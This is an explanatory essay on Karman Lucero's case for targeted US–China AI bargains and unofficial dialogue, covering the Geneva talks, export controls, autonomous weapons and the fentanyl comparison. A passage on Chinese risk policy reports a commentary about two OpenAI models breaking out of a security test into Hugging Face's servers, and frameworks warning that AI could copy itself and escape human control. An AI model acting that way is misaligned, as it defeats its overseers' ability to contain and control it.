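# Karman Lucero on the prospects for US–China dialogue about AI

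## Who is Karman Lucero, and which talks is the argument about?

Karman Lucero, a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, writes on how China and the United States govern artificial intelligence. In the essay *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* (2024), Lucero argues that the two governments are unlikely to agree on a general AI treaty, because the subject is too broad and their goals differ too much. Lucero thinks they can still manage some of the risks through "multiple, targeted bargains", each covering one AI use or one danger, and through unofficial meetings of experts, which could achieve much more than official meetings.

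Lucero wrote this essay three months after the US and Chinese governments first met to discuss AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American and Chinese companies were by then competing to build the most capable AI systems, and the US government had restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. These export controls come up repeatedly in the argument. Lucero tries to work out what talks can achieve during such a rivalry, and devotes much of the essay to interpreting what happened at Geneva.

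### Career and writings

Before Yale, Lucero worked in Microsoft's US Government Affairs Office on AI and telecoms law and on criminal justice reform, according to the biography at DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Lucero then worked on a project about how AI affects law and society at the Data & Society Research Institute, which studies the social effects of technology. Lucero speaks and reads Mandarin, and was a visiting scholar at Peking University's law school in the summer of 2024 and at Renmin University's a year later.

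Lucero also runs meetings of the kind the essay recommends. According to *AI Governance*, a 2025 event notice from the University of Pennsylvania's centre for the study of contemporary China (CSCC), Lucero leads several unofficial dialogues on governing military and civilian AI. Academics, company staff and other experts from the United States, China and other countries take part. Yale Center Beijing adds in a May 2026 biography that policymakers attend some of them.

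Lucero therefore knows at first hand how Chinese experts discuss AI behind closed doors, which few American commentators do. The same work gives Lucero a professional stake in the value of unofficial dialogue, because an organiser's job depends on such meetings being useful. Readers of the essay could not easily see this, since Project Syndicate's author page, *Karman Lucero*, lists the Yale post but not the dialogues. Lucero's claims about what these meetings achieve need support from people who do not run them, though the stake is no reason to reject the argument.

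Lucero has published little on dialogue itself, only one long essay and some passages in two interviews. A much older law article sets out the view of Chinese institutions that underlies them.

- *Artificial Intelligence Regulation and China's Future* (2019), an article of 78 pages in the *Columbia Journal of Asian Law*. Lucero argues that China's declared ambitions in AI had so far served rhetorical and political goals more than substantive ones, and that the stress on rhetoric was making Chinese institutions worse at sharing information and dividing up tasks.
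- *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, which appeared on the commentary site Project Syndicate on 9 August 2024. This is the main statement on dialogue.
- Wang (2025), in *AI devt in China, the US should be two galaxies*, an interview that the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, published on 2 March 2025. Lucero calls for communication through official, academic and other expert channels, and contrasts a "race to the top" in AI with a race to the bottom.
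- Xiao (2025), in *Global Perspectives*, an interview for a centre on AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, with a publication date of 22 October 2025. Lucero thinks that the two countries could restart their dialogue but adds that "we are not there yet".

The date of the Fudan interview is slightly misleading. Lucero mentions a policy that the Trump administration was expected to announce in July, so the conversation must have taken place in the first half of 2025. Both interviews appeared in China, where a scholar who depends on Chinese partners probably chooses words somewhat carefully. The 2024 essay, written for an international readership, is blunter about the Chinese leadership than either interview.

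### Official talks, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part and whether the participants can commit their governments. In official talks, or Track I, government delegations speak for their states. Track II talks are unofficial meetings of academics, former officials, company staff and other experts, who cannot commit their governments. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials meet with outside experts without aiming to sign an agreement.

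Unofficial talks can involve people close to power. The China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue held its second meeting, by video, two days before Lucero's essay came out. According to the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs' *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2024), the institute's president chaired the Chinese side, which included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington. Craig Mundie, once Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, led the American side. Although none of these people could bind a government, they could all expect to reach someone in government.

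People who run such meetings value them as a place to try out ideas early. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* credits the think tank's long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University for exploring new issues before the two governments had settled their positions. Lucero makes a similar case but uses different terms in different texts. The essay is about "track-two" talks and does not mention Track 1.5, although Lucero has since organised meetings of both types. In the *Global Times* interview, Lucero divides dialogue into an official channel, people-to-people and academic exchanges, and other expert discussions. For most purposes, the distinction that matters to Lucero is between government-to-government talks and all others.

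### What Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023

The official talks that Lucero had in view began with a summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, south of San Francisco, after a period of poor relations. AI was a small item there. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), drugs and military communication each have a paragraph, while AI has one sentence. According to that sentence, the leaders agreed that their governments needed to hold talks to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and make AI safer.

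The Chinese account was shorter and, unlike the American one, did not say the two sides had agreed on a purpose. *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the two presidents agreed to establish government talks on artificial intelligence, but does not mention risk or safety. Under that description, the talks could cover anything to do with AI, including the chips that the United States would not sell.

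Well before Lucero's essay, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the result a "modest deliverable" and the Chinese wording the vaguer of the two in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023). He added that nobody knew which Chinese agency would take charge. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and has issued much of the country's binding AI regulation, was the lead author of Xi's proposal for global AI governance, but the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the Chinese delegation to Britain's AI Safety Summit earlier that month. Sheehan advised putting mutual awareness and the exchange of good practice ahead of binding agreements, because he thought each country's own regulations would do more than any treaty to make AI systems safe.

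Biden told reporters that the two countries would arrange for AI experts to meet on risk and safety, according to The Washington Times (2023), which also quoted critics warning that the Chinese government could not be trusted. By the following May, the White House was describing the Woodside commitment as one to convene "government experts", a phrase its readout of the summit did not use. The American side seems to have settled on a technical meeting, but the Chinese account of Woodside included no commitment to one.

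### The Geneva talks

The governments met six months later. On 13 May 2024 each announced an agenda, and the two still differed as they had in November. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) said the talks would cover how each government understood the "risks of advanced AI systems" and what it was trying to do about them. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reported that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's agenda covered technological risks, global governance, and "other issues of respective concern", a category that left the Chinese delegation free to raise whatever it liked.

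American officials also tried to lower expectations. One told the *South China Morning Post* that the meeting would not aim at "any particular deliverables" and that a joint statement was unlikely (Han 2024, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*). The two sides would explain their domestic approaches, exchange views on international governance, and discuss what each meant by "risk" and "safety".

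The delegations met the next day behind closed doors. The Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese came from the ministries of foreign affairs, of science and technology, and of industry and information technology, from the economic planning agency, from the CAC, and from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Technology officials led the American team and a Foreign Ministry diplomat led the Chinese one, a mismatch that is important to Lucero's argument.

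Almost everything the public knows about the discussion comes from two statements that the governments issued separately. In the White House's statement of 15 May, Watson called the exchange "candid and constructive". According to the statement, the American delegation discussed using AI for sustainable development in rich and poor countries, the need for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems, and building a global consensus around them. The delegation also raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and wanted to keep lines of communication open. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, that Watson did not explain what the misuse was or who else was responsible.

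The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania posted the Chinese statement on social media, and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated it. The Chinese delegation wanted AI to be "beneficial, safe, and fair" and the United Nations to play the leading role in governing it worldwide. The delegation took a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure" in AI, which Lucero reads as an objection to export controls. The ministry added that both sides recognised AI's opportunities and risks and reaffirmed what their presidents had agreed in San Francisco.

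The two governments' statements overlap little. Neither government named a specific danger they had agreed to work on, or announced a working group or a date for the next meeting. Both statements mention global governance, but the two countries disagree about it. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, lists the role of bodies like the UN as one of the points on which American and Chinese policy differ, along with the values that AI governance should reflect. Geopolitechs summed up the meeting as "very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome".

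Military questions may well have come up in Geneva, but there is no sign in the public record that they were the main business. Neither statement mentions military AI, and neither list of participants includes a defence ministry. In June 2024 a commentary at China-US Focus still treated the participation of defence departments as something for future talks. This evidence is hard to reconcile with *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), which describes Geneva as a meeting about military uses of AI.

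Lucero wrote that the Geneva talks had made it "painfully clear" that no grand bargain was near. The lack of an agreement is weak evidence for this, because the Americans had said beforehand that they wanted an exchange of views and no joint text. A first meeting would have ended much the same way even if a bargain had been possible later. The two governments' public statements are better evidence, because each government chose to include a complaint about the other's conduct that a meeting on AI safety could hardly settle.

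### No second round under Biden

The Chinese side had called Geneva the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue, which implies a series. Less than three weeks after Lucero's essay appeared, a second meeting looked likely. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, held talks with Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. They agreed to hold a second round of talks on AI "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). This time the American account was vaguer. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) says the two men discussed "progress and next steps" on AI safety and risk, but doesn't mention a second round. It does mention a telephone call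 between military commanders planned "in the near future", so the White House was willing to announce a next step where it had a firm one.

The Geneva delegations did not meet again while Biden was president. When Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024, they "took stock" of efforts on AI-related risks, in the words of the White House, and affirmed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This affirmation is known here as the Lima statement. Biden left office in January 2025, and Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The newsletter Pekingnology described the talks planned for that September as the first between the two countries specifically on AI safety since Trump's return to office.

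## Why does Lucero expect little from official talks?

Lucero traces the thin result at Geneva to how each country governs AI at home. In the Project Syndicate essay, Lucero argues that officials bring their domestic legal powers and political worries to talks, so Americans and Chinese mean different things by "AI governance" and want different things from a dialogue about it. Since neither country will soon change its institutions or basic goals, Lucero expects the official talks to continue and both governments to struggle to get what they want from them.

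### What American officials can offer

In the United States, separate agencies regulate AI in their own fields and mostly deal with particular harms. Lucero's example is the Food and Drug Administration, which makes rules for medical products that use AI. American governments prefer this approach partly because they want to encourage innovation, but Lucero also stresses legal obstacles. A general AI act like the European Union's would probably fail in Congress, and would face court challenges if it passed. Lucero thinks two 2024 Supreme Court decisions, *Murthy v. Missouri* and *Moody v. NetChoice*, support the idea that the Constitution protects code as speech. *Murthy* is weak support, because the Court rejected the case on standing, finding that the plaintiffs had no right to sue. *Moody* is more relevant, but it was about how social media platforms choose and rank posts, which is very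 different from training a dangerous model.

The exception is national security, where the government has broad authority over military uses of AI and, "arguably", over exports of advanced chips. American officials can therefore make commitments about weapons, but can offer little more than voluntary principles for private companies. Lucero thinks this shaped their goals for dialogue, which were some general standards and a discussion of specific dangers, such as autonomous weapons, AI-assisted biological attacks, and advanced hardware or software reaching non-state groups.

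According to Lucero, the Americans saw dialogue as a way to discuss threats, separately from the rest of the US–China relationship. Their choice of delegates fits that view. Tarun Chhabra was the White House's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Both worked mainly on technology policy rather than relations with China.

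### Why politics comes first for the Chinese leadership

Lucero describes Chinese AI governance as more than command from the top. Chinese agencies also regulate AI sector by sector and draw on academics and companies for advice. The difference is that the leadership cares more about politics, control of the public narrative and power than about the technology. When Lucero wrote, the only binding national rules on AI came from the CAC and dealt mainly with content. Chatbots had to conform to "socialist values" and to the party's positions on sensitive topics.

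Everyone who works on AI in China must also respect the party leadership's "discourse power", by which Lucero means its right to lead discussion of AI. Chinese experts and regulators argue about AI constantly, but rarely in public, and few have dared to contradict national policy since the government's crackdown on technology companies in 2021 and 2022. Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, cannot tour the world calling for different AI rules the way Sam Altman of OpenAI can.

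Chinese leaders guard the subject closely at home, so they are unlikely to let engineers or executives negotiate about it abroad. Yang Tao, whom Geopolitechs identifies as director-general of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation at Geneva. Lucero concludes that, for the Chinese side, the meeting was more about US–China relations than AI governance.

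The choice of Yang is weaker evidence for this than Lucero suggests. Foreign ministries ordinarily run a country's bilateral talks, and Center also worked for one. Lucero acknowledges that the Chinese delegation included the CAC and both technology ministries. But the conclusion does not depend on who led the delegation. A week after the Geneva talks, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, also expected the "overall temperature of relations" to affect how much later talks could do.

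### The 2019 article

Lucero was studying the party's wish to control how people talk about AI well before there was any dialogue. In the 2019 law article, Lucero examined the Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan set targets for the size of the "core" AI industry and of "related" industries without clearly distinguishing the two, and it contained few details about how to govern the technology. Lucero read it mainly as an announcement to foreigners that China would lead, and to Chinese companies and officials that the central government would still be in charge if AI transformed society. In Lucero's view, regulating AI was "a claim over rhetorical and physical spaces", and over the future.

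Lucero argues that because nobody has settled what "AI" covers, a government that controls the definition can also decide what counts as success. Lucero quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". On this view, the central government benefits from leaving the term vague, at least for a while, and other people's definitions become threatening. The article also cites a white paper from a Chinese standards institute, which recommended technical standards partly as a way to increase China's *huayuquan* internationally. Lucero translated this word as "rhetorical power" in 2019, though the usual translation is "discourse power". The white paper uses it to mean China's influence over other countries, whereas the 2024 essay uses it to mean the leadership's authority over everyone else in China.

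Two parts of the later case against a grand bargain already appear in Lucero's earlier work. Lucero warned that a law on "AI" in general could regulate everything and nothing, which is also a good reason to doubt a general treaty. And if Chinese leaders treat the definition of AI as a source of power, they will be reluctant to agree on a shared definition of AI risk with a foreign delegation.

The article is somewhat dated, though, because its evidence comes mostly from plans and white papers of 2017 and 2018. The CAC has since issued rules on algorithms, deepfakes and AI-generated content that Lucero's own essay calls "stringent", so it would now be hard to argue that Chinese AI policy is mostly rhetoric. The point about who gets to define AI is less dated, since the CAC's rules on what a chatbot may say are an example of it.

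### Why export controls came up in talks about risk

At Geneva the American delegation tried to discuss AI risks separately from export controls, and the Chinese delegation refused. The refusal follows from Lucero's account, because if the talks are about the relationship as a whole, Chinese officials have no reason to leave out export controls, one of their main complaints about it.

Lucero adds that many Chinese experts on AI governance distrusted the American approach, which they saw as disingenuous or as "a gambit to lock China into second place". They saw AI's dangers as rather abstract or distant, while the controls were already hurting Chinese companies. Their suspicion is understandable, because an agreement by both countries to be cautious could preserve the lead of the one with free access to the best chips. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges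 on AI*, published by the state-run Global Times, likewise cites observers who thought Washington's "obsession" with AI as a field of competition was hindering cooperation.

The American delegation also made the separation harder to believe, because it included officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the controls. National security is the one field in which the US government has wide powers over AI, and it is also how the government justifies the controls. So the Americans wanted to discuss security threats with the Chinese, who had already been affected by the controls, the main US response to those threats.

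### Did Biden's order leave private developers alone?

Three of Lucero's premises need checking against what governments have done. One is that Biden's October 2023 executive order did "not seek to regulate the technology's private use", probably because the administration thought it lacked the authority.

This is true only on a narrow reading. The order required companies training the most powerful general models to give the government their safety test results, according to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023). They also had to disclose how they trained the models and protected them from hackers, a duty that Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) expected to fall on OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *The AI Executive Order* that the duty was ongoing and applied even to companies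 that only intended to build such a model.

In Lucero's defence, these were duties to report on development and did not restrict anyone's use of AI. They also rested on the Defense Production Act, a national-security law from 1950, so they fall under Lucero's exception for national security. But a reader who knew the order only from the essay would wrongly think that the government that sent the American delegation to Geneva did not require the leading laboratories to report to it.

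The premise fits American policy better now. Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. A new order in June 2026 set up voluntary oversight of the most advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the new order's text prohibits any licensing requirement. But a president, not a court, ended the reporting duties. The limits on what American officials can promise about private developers therefore look more political, and easier to change, than Lucero's emphasis on the Constitution suggests.

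### Does the Chinese government still see AI risks as distant?

Lucero said that Chinese experts considered the risks distant. Lucero did not attribute this view to the government, writing only that it did not necessarily see shared concerns, such as AI in nuclear decisions, as more urgent than its political goals or separate from them. Chinese policy on the risks began to change visibly within weeks.

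The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, sets out the sequence. In September 2024 a safety framework written under the CAC's guidance said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A new version a year later warned of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies told developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. Xi said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". A more recent framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

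On 16 November 2026, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that humans did not intend and might even threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs also cautions that some may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

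So it is no longer accurate to say that Chinese authorities treat these dangers as remote. The CAC also does more than police content, the main subject of Lucero's 2024 comments on its rules.

Yet the link to export controls remains. In the same essay, Qing Yuan complains that "certain countries" have imposed round after round of unilateral export controls, and says that the resulting loss of trust has held up work on military AI and joint risk assessment. Qing Yuan recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. In July *Qiushi*'s website had published a commentary by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), about two OpenAI models that broke out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan treated loss of control as a real danger,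 blamed lax American attitudes to safety, and ended by opposing the overuse of "national security" in AI, a familiar Chinese objection to the controls.

Lucero had suggested that the controls got so much attention because the risks seemed far away. Chinese officials now see the risks as much closer, but they still raise the controls. This weakens that part of the explanation and makes it more convincing that, as the other part holds, they treat AI as one piece of the whole US–China relationship.

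### Have the controls stayed?

Lucero expected American export controls to remain, and they have, though in a different form. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China for a 25% fee. Babic and Wong (2026) write in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that the decision sent "ripples through the American establishment". But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

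Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter. On 17 November its interim chief executive said that it had stopped shipping them, but not why or whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The day before, the Commerce Department had tightened controls on data centres abroad, which must now identify their end users if they serve Chinese companies. Those companies had been renting American computing power that they could not buy (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The ban on selling China the most advanced American chips remained in force.

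Lucero was therefore right that the controls would last, but they have proved more negotiable than his essay implies. AsiaOne describes the licences as part of an arrangement that Washington and Beijing negotiated, so Chinese officials have good reason to keep bringing up chips.

American officials do not keep the controls separate from the wider relationship either. Trump suggested in November that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with the Chinese government. This is a problem for Lucero's contrast, because although the Chinese insisted in 2024 that AI was part of the overall relationship, by 2026 the American president was treating chip restrictions in much the same way.

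### Are the talks mainly a way to attack the controls?

Critics of the dialogue explain what happened at Geneva more simply. They say the Chinese government wants the controls lifted, and talks about AI risk give it a place to demand this. If they are right, discourse power and domestic regulation matter little. The Chinese delegation would have complained about the controls under either explanation, so its complaints at Geneva don't show which one is correct.

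The two explanations predict different behaviour. If chip controls are their main concern, Chinese officials should refuse agreements on AI risk that don't ease them, and cooperate less whenever the US government tightens them. If Lucero is right, cooperation should depend on the overall relationship between the two countries, and party leaders should keep tight control of the talks even after a large US concession on chips.

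Some of the evidence supports Lucero's view. Xi joined Biden in the Lima statement on nuclear weapons while the controls were in place, although that promise required little of China. The Chinese government has also put safety demands on its own AI developers, which it would not have needed to do if its concern about risk were only a debating point. It may have other motives for talking. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that the Chinese government hoped to gain insight and influence from international discussions of AI, and to look like a responsible power.

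The events of November 2026 are harder to interpret. Days after the new rule on data centres, Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account of their meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, even though China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures. This seems to fit Lucero's pattern, in which the leaders' relationship matters more than the latest restriction. But in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says she thinks the Chinese government wants to stay close to Trump because it needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". If she is right, China promised to cooperate on AI partly to prevent more controls.

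A large and lasting relaxation of the controls would be a better test. If the Chinese government then let the CAC's specialists deal directly with their American counterparts, without diplomats in charge, that would suggest the critics are right and count against Lucero's account of discourse power. The H200 licences might have provided such a test, but Nvidia stopped shipping after one quarter of substantial sales.

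## What does Lucero think dialogue can achieve, and through whom?

Lucero does not expect a general treaty, and so proposes in the Project Syndicate essay that talks should aim "to solve a specific problem related to a particular AI use". Examples include rules for autonomous weapons, the use of AI in cybersecurity, a commitment that humans will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and an emergency line between the two leaders. Lucero thinks that AI talks cannot settle the disputes over Taiwan and trade, and that the United States should not try to harmonise its policies on misinformation with China's.

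Others would choose different subjects. Shortly before the Geneva talks, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* proposed that the governments discuss deepfakes, labels for AI-generated media and limits on information operations. Lucero's list looks more realistic, given how closely the party guards its control of content. But Lucero does not say how anyone would word, verify or enforce a targeted bargain, so the essay is more useful for choosing subjects than for drafting agreements.

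### Who should be in the room?

Lucero mainly suggests involving more regulators in the official talks. The Geneva delegations included some agencies that govern AI, but Lucero thinks the discussions would be more substantive if regulators could meet their counterparts more often. That might correct the mismatch at Geneva, where American technical experts met Chinese foreign-policy experts, as Singer (2026) writes for the Carnegie Endowment.

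This suggestion is hard to reconcile with Lucero's own account of China. If party leaders think AI is too important to leave to technical experts, they will hesitate to let regulators speak freely to foreigners. Some Chinese regulators also lack an American counterpart. The US Food and Drug Administration could discuss medical AI with a Chinese medical regulator, but the CAC's AI rules were mainly about content when Lucero wrote, and no American agency does that job.

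Ryan Hass, a former US official, calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) because the delegations arrived with different expectations about the agenda. If he is right, diplomats could fix some of the trouble by agreeing on an agenda beforehand, without changing either country's institutions.

Lucero expects more from Track II dialogue, which could do "most of the heavy lifting" on specific problems. Academics, companies and think tanks can share good practice and build trust in one field, and so help prepare for agreements between governments.

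### Three channels and a "race to the top"

In the March 2025 interview with Wang of the *Global Times*, Lucero argued for two more channels alongside the official one, because AI is "too big for just government actors to decide everything". The first would be for people-to-people and academic exchanges, and the second for other experts. Lucero sees many areas where the two countries could cooperate on technology, but says they lack the political will.

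In the same interview, Lucero warns that countries that treat AI only as a security matter will end up in a "race to the bottom", with fewer opportunities for everyone. A "race to the top" is competition that also benefits outsiders. Lucero's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a powerful open-source model. It had also published papers on how the model worked, so developers anywhere could use its methods. The 2024 essay likewise welcomed competition to offer AI tools to developing countries.

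Open release also gives capable software to non-state groups, one of the dangers that Lucero says American officials want to discuss with China. Lucero does not resolve this difficulty, telling governments to consider the benefits to consumers as well as national security, but not how to weigh them.

The interview, published in a Chinese state outlet, includes Lucero's criticism of security-first thinking, which fits the Chinese government's case against export controls. It omits discourse power and the CAC's rules on content, both central to the essay, so although it is a fair guide to what Lucero supports, it gives a poor picture of the obstacles Lucero sees.

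### An agreement on autonomous weapons

Lucero's main example is an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human deciding each time. The two governments would have to agree on basic principles and then understand how each military would carry the agreement out, because no president will approve every use of a drone. Lucero thinks Track II can supply this more detailed understanding.

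DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes unofficial meetings whose American participants include Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Around 2020 the group was working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan says the two sides were "talking past each other" until they put their definitions in writing. Experts in a separate dialogue, which Brookings runs with Tsinghua University in Beijing, agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control and should respect the laws of war on distinguishing civilians from combatants and on proportionate force. Experts can agree on principles like these, but only governments can adopt them as policy and decide which weapons they cover.

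Carrying out the principles is harder. In one session of Shanahan's group, a Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75%. When the Americans asked whether a 25% risk of an accident was acceptable, he replied, "One dead American?" The former US official who told the story was not sure the Chinese official was joking. Two governments could agree to "appropriate human control" without ever discovering a disagreement like this. The group went on to draft standards for testing military AI. But real test results and operating procedures belong to the armed forces, and only a government can disclose them or order changes.

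The group also discussed what should happen after an accident. Neither country would likely let the other's government investigate its military, so the experts worked on standards for an investigation that both could trust. The country responsible would have to find the cause and keep the weapon out of use until it had fixed the fault. Again, a government would have to accept the procedure and share the findings.

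So experts have done the kind of detailed work that Lucero describes, and it has exposed real differences. But in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by Tsinghua's AI project team, Sun Chenghao advises the governments to build on the principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues". Sun sees more room for cooperation on civilian uses of AI.

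### Nuclear arms and the hotline

Lucero thinks AI is harder to govern than nuclear technology, which has long been the subject of international agreements, because many more parts of government and society use AI. Even if leaders settle a policy, many people have to apply it. R. David Edelman, another participant in the Brookings dialogue, adds that AI came from private companies with help from universities, so no state has a monopoly on it.

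AI software is so widely held that it makes sense to include companies and academics in the talks. But this also makes the software hard to inspect, which is a reason to expect less from any agreement. An American expert might learn how the Chinese military intends to apply a rule and still not know whether it does. Lucero doesn't discuss verification, which Sun says is difficult even in nuclear arms control. Targeted bargains may work best where only a few people make the decision, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons.

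Lucero also recalls the hotline that American and Soviet leaders set up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to prevent escalation that neither wanted. Lucero thinks American and Chinese leaders have "ample grounds to do the same" because AI is already used in warfare and tension is rising around Taiwan and in the South China Sea.

A hotline lets leaders exchange messages quickly, but they also have to believe each other. Shanahan's group ran an exercise in which one country's weapon hit a plane and killed the other country's pilot. The first country then tried to show that an algorithm had failed and the attack was unintended. According to DefenseScoop, participants soon saw that nobody would believe this in a relationship as tense as the one between the United States and China. The country responsible could prove its case only if it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards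 and on making its systems transparent. Xiao Qian, in the Tsinghua collection, expects the problem to get worse as systems become more autonomous, because governments will find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack.

Besides a secure line, an AI hotline would therefore require the two governments to agree on what counts as an incident, keep records that show what a system did, and have people on duty who can interpret them. An agreement on autonomous weapons would require most of the same work.

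### Did Track II help with fentanyl?

Lucero's most recent comparison is with fentanyl, the synthetic opioid involved in most American overdose deaths. Lucero writes that Track II dialogues and police cooperation began to produce results after Biden and Xi reached a political agreement in 2023, and describes a Chinese crackdown on "fentanyl factories". That description of the problem is a little out of date, because China placed all fentanyl-type drugs under control in 2019 and Chinese suppliers then switched to selling the ingredients to Mexican gangs.

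The cooperation was real, and it continued after Lucero wrote:

- In January 2024 the governments launched a working group on drugs, which the White House's *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Inaugural Meeting* (2024) called a key outcome of the Woodside summit.
- In August 2024 Chinese authorities announced controls on seven more chemicals. That November, after American prosecutors indicted a company called Hubei Aoks, Chinese police told them of arrests and said the company no longer existed.
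- In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on China over fentanyl and raised them to 20%. The Chinese government said that these "dealt a heavy blow" to cooperation, but it still controlled two more chemicals that summer. Trump cut the rate to 10% after meeting Xi in October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). In November China began to require licences for exports of 13 chemicals to North America.
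- In May 2026, just after a Trump–Xi summit, China added three chemicals to that list. In August Chinese police arrested 21 people in a joint case with the FBI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026).

American overdose deaths fell from 105,007 in 2023 to 79,384 in 2024, and provisional figures for 2025 are near 70,000. Some researchers think a fentanyl shortage contributed, possibly caused by Chinese controls on ingredients. Liu (2026), in *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, considers this plausible but unproven, since better treatment and wider access to naloxone, an overdose antidote, may also have saved lives. Liu told Congress in June 2026 that there was still little public evidence that the new rules had led to seizures, prosecutions or refused licences. The August arrests are some evidence of enforcement, though the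 account of them comes from China's police ministry.

Track II's role is much harder to identify. In Brookings' *The limits of renewed US-China counternarcotics cooperation* (2024), Vanda Felbab-Brown credits the resumption to China's wish to stabilise relations and to American diplomacy, backed by indictments, sanctions and visa refusals, and does not mention unofficial talks. An unofficial channel did exist, since Zha Daojiong, a Peking University professor, took part in a China–US healthcare Track II. He called for more dialogue on opioids in *No reason US and China can’t renew cooperation in health sciences*. He later drew on his Track II experience in a talk on fentanyl whose audience included people from the Ministry of Public Security, according to Peking University's *44th SIS Alumni Salon*. This shows how an expert's ideas could have reached the police, but not that they affected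 policy.

The case is better evidence for targeted bargains than for Track II, but its timing suggests that cooperation on drugs depends on progress in high-level politics. China suspended all such cooperation in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Cooperation resumed at one summit, and China extended its export controls soon after two others. Zha (2026), in *Sino-US Action Against Drugs Keeps Functional Cooperation High*, argues by contrast that such cooperation can work without progress on high-level political matters.

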